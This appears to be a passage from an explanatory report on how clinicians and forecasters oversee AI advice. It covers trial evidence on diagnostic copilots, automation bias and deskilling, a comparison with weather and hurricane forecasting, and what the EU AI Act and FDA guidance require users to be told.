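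In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three 74.6% of the time when an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses during the consultation, compared with 62.3% without it.

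The assistant also ran hidden in the consultations where doctors had no help, so the researchers could measure how often doctors made the same mistakes on their own. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they could not. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

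### What happened to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, provided the care. For 52 of the 103 officers, GPT-4o read the notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

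A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel considered the officers' response justified in 28.4% of cases. In this trial, the officers seem to have relied on the advice too little more often than too much.

The panel also preferred the notes of officers who had the AI, but better notes do not guarantee better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested similar advice at two clinics in Nigeria, where health workers wrote a plan for each patient and could revise it after seeing the AI's advice. Academic doctors who later read the notes rated the revised plans more highly. Doctors at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients without knowing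 which plan was which, saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also did not show that the AI had helped detect more disease. A hospital that judged its AI by reading records could conclude that it worked even if patients were no better off.

### A poor alarm and a successful triage

A hospital that relies on the maker's figures can overestimate how well an alarm works. Epic, an American company that sells electronic health records, had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the alarm independently on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63.

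The alarm went off in 6,971 of those stays, or 18%. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, and the alarm caught 843 of them, missing two-thirds. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, partly because sepsis is rare. Of the patients the alarm caught, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics. Doctors were already treating most of the others for sepsis when it went off. Epic has since revised the model.

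In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, a system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This cut the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and the share of women recalled unnecessarily was nearly the same in both.

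Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, many of which an earlier reading might have caught. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without, so the reduction in readings did not lead to more missed cancers. The score mainly determined how much human attention each mammogram received, which is close to what Agarwal and colleagues recommend. But the radiologists could also see the score and the system's marks on suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of the triage from that of the advice.

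### Lost skill

Bainbridge's warning that people lose skills they no longer use has some support in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out polyps. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

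The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. It covered only a few months, so it does not show whether the loss lasts or whether practice without the AI would reverse it. Agweyu and colleagues cite the study as a reason to research which designs keep clinicians thinking.

### How forecasters get a probability and check it

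A weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and calculates how the atmosphere will change. The estimate is never exact, and small errors in it grow. Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting points and call the set of runs an ensemble. If it rains in a town in 30 of 50 runs, the raw probability of rain there is 60%.

The runs can all be wrong together, so forecasters compare them with what happened. The 50 predicted temperatures divide the temperature scale into 51 intervals, including the one below the lowest prediction and the one above the highest. If the ensemble represents the uncertainty well, the real temperature is equally likely to fall in any of them. It should therefore fall outside the ensemble's range on about 2 days in 51, or 4%. If that happens on 12% of days, the range is too narrow, and forecasters can widen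 it to match the record.

Weather offices soon learn whether their forecasts were right. An office that forecasts rain every day for 20 towns collects 7,300 forecasts with outcomes in a year, though neighbouring towns share the same weather, so these provide weaker evidence than 7,300 independent forecasts would. In 1977 Murphy and Winkler found that American forecasters' probabilities of rain were close to perfectly calibrated.

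The US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast of a storm's path every six hours and publishes its forecast errors each year. Since June 2025, its forecasters have seen predictions from a Google DeepMind AI model that produces 50 possible paths for each storm. In its first Atlantic season, the model predicted paths more accurately than the conventional models. The forecasters still write the official forecast and treat the AI model as one source among several. They had evidence of its accuracy within months, because a single season provides hundreds of forecasts to check.

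### What people make of the forecast cone

The best-known display of a hurricane forecast is the cone, a shaded area that widens along the storm's expected path. Under the long-standing method, the Center finds the distance that two-thirds of its forecast errors from the previous five years stayed within, separately for one day ahead, two days ahead and so on. It then draws circles with those radii along the path and joins them.

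The cone is therefore much like a prediction set with an error rate of one-third, and it has the same weakness, which is that its coverage is an average over past cases. It is equally wide for a storm on a steady course and for one that could turn either way. It also shows only where the storm's centre may go, while dangerous wind and flooding can extend far outside it. If AI makes the forecasts more accurate, the cone will be too wide until the older errors drop out of the five-year record.

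People often misread the cone on hurricane forecast maps. After the Florida hurricanes of 2004, Broad and colleagues found that residents treated the edge of the cone as the limit of the danger, or looked only at the line down the middle. Ruginski and colleagues (2016) found that people took the widening cone to mean that the storm would grow. Showing many possible paths avoids this error, but people then overestimate the danger to a place that lies on one of the lines.

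There is less evidence on officials. Before Hurricane Ian in 2022, Lee County in Florida didn't order people to evacuate until the day before the storm struck. Earlier forecasts had centered the storm's path further north, but a single case can't show whether officials misread the forecast cone or had other reasons to wait.

Simple probabilities can also confuse people. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. New York was the only city where a majority chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three in ten days with such a forecast. Many others thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. People can still use a probability they can't define. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had participants decide when to salt roads to prevent ice, and those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those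 who saw only a predicted temperature.

### Which differences matter

| | Weather forecasting | Hospital diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome known | Usually within days, for every forecast | After hours or years, and often only if a doctor orders a test |
| Calibration checks | Routine | Often left to the maker or to occasional outside studies |
| Cost of a false alarm | Needless evacuations, and less response to later warnings | Staff time, needless tests and ignored alarms |
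| Training | Forecasters regularly see how their probabilities turned out | Doctors seldom do |

A weather office finds out whether it rained regardless of what it forecast. But a hospital's record stays incomplete no matter how often the hospital checks it, as in the biopsy case.

Routine checking matters when choosing a system. Outsiders found the sepsis alarm's weakness by comparing its warnings with outcomes, and any hospital with enough records could have done the same. But good checking does not ensure that the people who receive a figure will use it well, as the cone shows.

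The evidence that fast feedback causes good judgment is weaker. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found in 1981 that doctors greatly overestimated the chance that patients had pneumonia, in sharp contrast to the rain forecasts. But pneumonia and rain also differed in how common they were and in the consequences of an error, and a doctor who fears missing pneumonia has a reason to estimate high. Experiments that gave feedback to only some people provide better evidence. In the study by Ma and colleagues, practice with feedback improved people's calibration and accuracy, but they still followed wrong advice about as often.

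False alarms probably weaken the response to warnings. Roughly 70% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. The study was not a randomized experiment, so other differences between the areas may have contributed. The clinical trials provide even less evidence on training, because they did not compare trained doctors with untrained ones. A hospital could test both feedback and training by giving a randomly chosen group of its doctors a monthly record of their probability estimates and the outcomes, then comparing how well these doctors and the others reject wrong advice.

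## What does the law require users to be told?

Hospitals can largely choose what their doctors see alongside an AI system's output, but legislators have begun to set minimum requirements. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risks. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and whether software counts as a device depends partly on whether a doctor can independently check its recommendations. Both approaches are based on the assumption that a person with the right information can catch a system's mistakes.

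### The European rules

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. If a hospital buys software that reads breast scans, the maker is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It is also high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

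Article 13 covers what the provider tells the deployer. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, deployers must be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include:

- the accuracy that deployers can expect, how the provider measured it, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it
- when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people
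- where applicable, information that helps deployers explain and interpret the output
- the measures that support human oversight

Under Article 13, a maker that knew its system was right on only 70% of scans of dense breast tissue would have to disclose the weakness in its instructions. A maker that had never tested dense tissue separately might still have to warn of a foreseeable problem, but it would have no accuracy figure to give. The instructions go to the hospital, and Article 13 does not require the warning to appear on the doctor's screen when she reads a scan of dense tissue.

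Article 14 requires providers to make human oversight possible. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term used in the article itself, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention time to check outputs, although "support" could include it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* adds that employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them.

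Article 86 gives some of those people a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. Someone refused a loan could use this right. A patient with a suspicious lump probably could not, because software that reads scans is high-risk as a medical device, not under Annex III.

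The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right will probably have limited practical effect, partly because EU data-protection law already contains an equivalent one.

Deployers may also struggle to describe the AI's role accurately. Few analysts in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues mentioned the agent when they justified their choices. A loan officer could also give a sincere explanation that left out the AI's influence. To describe that influence accurately, the bank would need a record of her opinion before and after she saw the output. Even a good explanation under Article 86 can't help the person who made the decision, because it comes afterward.

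### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards were late and member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time.

| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 4: staff's knowledge of AI | In force since February 2025, but weaker since July 2026 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for Annex III uses | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
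| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for Annex I products such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, with uncertain effect |

Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Organisations now have to take measures to support this knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

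The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the Act's general starting date applies to it. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A court could hold that the right already exists, since Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, or it could hold that no system is yet high-risk in law. The Act's exemption for older systems favours the second view. If a high-risk system is on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act will generally bind its provider and deployers only if the system's design later changes significantly.

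That exemption will outlast the postponement. A maker that sells the first unit of a scan reader before August 2028 can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change. A private hospital that buys one in 2029 may therefore get instructions that never had to meet Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Commission can also relax Articles 13 and 14 for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify which.

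The standards matter because the Act states its goals in general terms and does not define how much transparency is sufficient. It presumes that a provider complies if it follows the official standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns how providers manage quality.

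### The American test: can the doctor check?

Under a 2016 US law, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, so its maker does not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on where the line falls. It is not binding, but it sets out how the agency interprets the law. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, gives four conditions that the software must meet:

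- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgment.
- It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that reads breast scans is a device because it analyses images, no matter how well its results are explained. Independent review matters for other tools, such as one that recommends drugs for a patient with kidney disease. The FDA recommends that these tools come with a plain-language account of their purpose, the data they need, and how the maker developed and tested them. The account should let a doctor judge whether the patients in the test data resemble hers, and whether the tool's performance is unknown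 or varies for some groups.

All of that describes the tool in general, but the FDA also recommends that the output itself give relevant facts about the patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data. A doctor could then see, for instance, that the tool had no recent kidney test, and would have a specific reason to doubt its recommendation for that patient.

Software for urgent decisions does not meet the requirement for independent review, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check it. The FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. A tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is therefore a device, while one that estimates longer-term risk from the same data may not be. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained which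 decisions count as time-critical. A busy doctor may have as little time to check a routine recommendation as an urgent one.

The requirement works best when a recommendation follows from something the doctor can look up. If the tool cites a dosing guideline and the patient's latest test result, she can compare the two. If the recommendation comes from a statistical pattern in a million patient records, she can read how the maker found the pattern but can't retrace how it applies to her patient. Both tools might satisfy the FDA, because the legal test is what the maker intends the software to enable, and the guidance says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test it with users. An explanation that persuades doctors without helping them check the recommendation could therefore help keep a tool outside the FDA's review, leaving the doctor's own check as the main safeguard.

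In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on software that is a device, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), and still listed it as a draft in July 2026. The draft recommends what makers should submit when they seek permission to sell a device, including evidence on whether the device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes the draft's recommendation that the information accompanying a device include performance figures, known limitations and context for the output. According to a guide by the consultancy Blue Goat Cyber, the draft also covers confidence intervals and results for subgroups.

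A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about an average. If a system was right on 900 of 1,000 test scans, its accuracy is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 88% to 92%. If 100 of those scans showed dense tissue and the system was right on 70 of them, the interval for dense tissue is about 61% to 79%. These intervals can help a hospital choose a system. But a doctor could easily misread the narrow range around 90% as meaning that the system is 88% to 92% sure about the next patient.

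### Average accuracy and the single case

The rules differ in who gets the information and whether it concerns the system or the case:

| Rule | Who gets the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The deployer | Accuracy in general and, when appropriate, for groups |
| Article 26 | Workers and people subject to decisions | The fact that an AI system is in use |
| Article 86 | The affected person, after the decision | The AI's role in her case |
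| FDA guidance on decision support | The health professional | How the maker built and tested the tool, and gaps in this patient's data |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | The FDA and users | Performance and known limitations |

The FDA's guidance on decision support comes closest to calling for the information a doctor needs to decide about one patient. Other rules emphasize general performance, and a developer can satisfy a rule by stating an average accuracy that hides the fact that a system is useless. System A gives every patient the same 20% chance of cancer, which amounts to calling every lump benign, so its maker could truthfully advertise 80% accuracy. System B is 86% accurate if it counts lumps above 50% as malignant. A hospital couldn't tell from those two figures that only System B is useful to its doctors. Even an average that isn't misleading may do little to help the person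 who decides, as in the study by Behzad and colleagues.

Article 13 could support a better disclosure, because it requires, where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output. For a system that reports percentages, this could reasonably include a calibration table. The table would show the hospital what share of the lumps reported at 60% proved malignant, separately for ordinary and dense tissue. But the article does not expressly require such a table, or even that a system report its confidence. A standard could specify both.

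### Can people do the job the law gives them?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people are mostly unable to do this, yet the policies make it acceptable to use a flawed algorithm because a person is supposedly there to correct it. The policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and sellers avoid responsibility, since a front-line worker can be blamed for an error she had little chance of catching.

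Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and give evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both for public review before adopting it. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

The experiments support a weaker version of Green's claim, which is that how well people oversee AI depends heavily on the task and on what they can check. For example, doctors who used ChatGPT did better with case-by-case warnings, but radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw an AI's probabilities. Lawmakers therefore can't assume that oversight will work, or that it will fail, in a given setting.

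Defenders of the AI Act can rightly reply that it does not substitute a human overseer for a sound system, because providers must also manage risks, control the quality of their data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. But the overseer may still miss the errors that remain, which Article 14 exists to address.

Article 14 is weak on automation bias because it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency. Awareness did not fully protect doctors who had taken a course on AI, and people warned that their AI was overconfident rejected good advice along with bad. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should demand awareness instead of regulating the risk itself. They also argue that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers, although a deployer's working conditions can cause automation bias too. Even if a provider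 designs the display carefully, for example, the hospital decides how many scans a doctor must read per hour.

Another reply to Green is that regulators can turn oversight duties into tests. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. The website *EU AI Act human oversight* lists ways each duty can go unmet and the evidence a reviewer could look for. The duty on automation bias is not met, for example, if the system presents its output as a settled answer. A reviewer would look for an indication of confidence and for something that slows people down before consequential actions. For the duty to interpret output correctly, she would look for explanations that the provider had tested with the people who will oversee the system.

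Most of these checks establish only that a feature exists. A system that overstates its confidence would pass the check for an indication of confidence, and that indication might lead people to follow its errors more often. A stronger test would measure what overseers do. A hospital could give its doctors 1,000 past scans with known outcomes, 100 of them with a wrong AI report, and count how many wrong reports they reject and how many right ones they keep. If they rejected 60 of the 100 wrong reports, the true rejection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The hospital should also have doctors read comparable scans without the AI, to learn whether the AI's reports cause errors that the doctors would not otherwise make.

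Green also wants evidence that oversight works, so the remaining disagreement is about what should happen when overseers fail a test of it. In Green's view, the agency could no longer cite their oversight as a reason to use the system. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test and sets no pass mark. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to research on automation bias, which would give regulators a basis for demanding a test.
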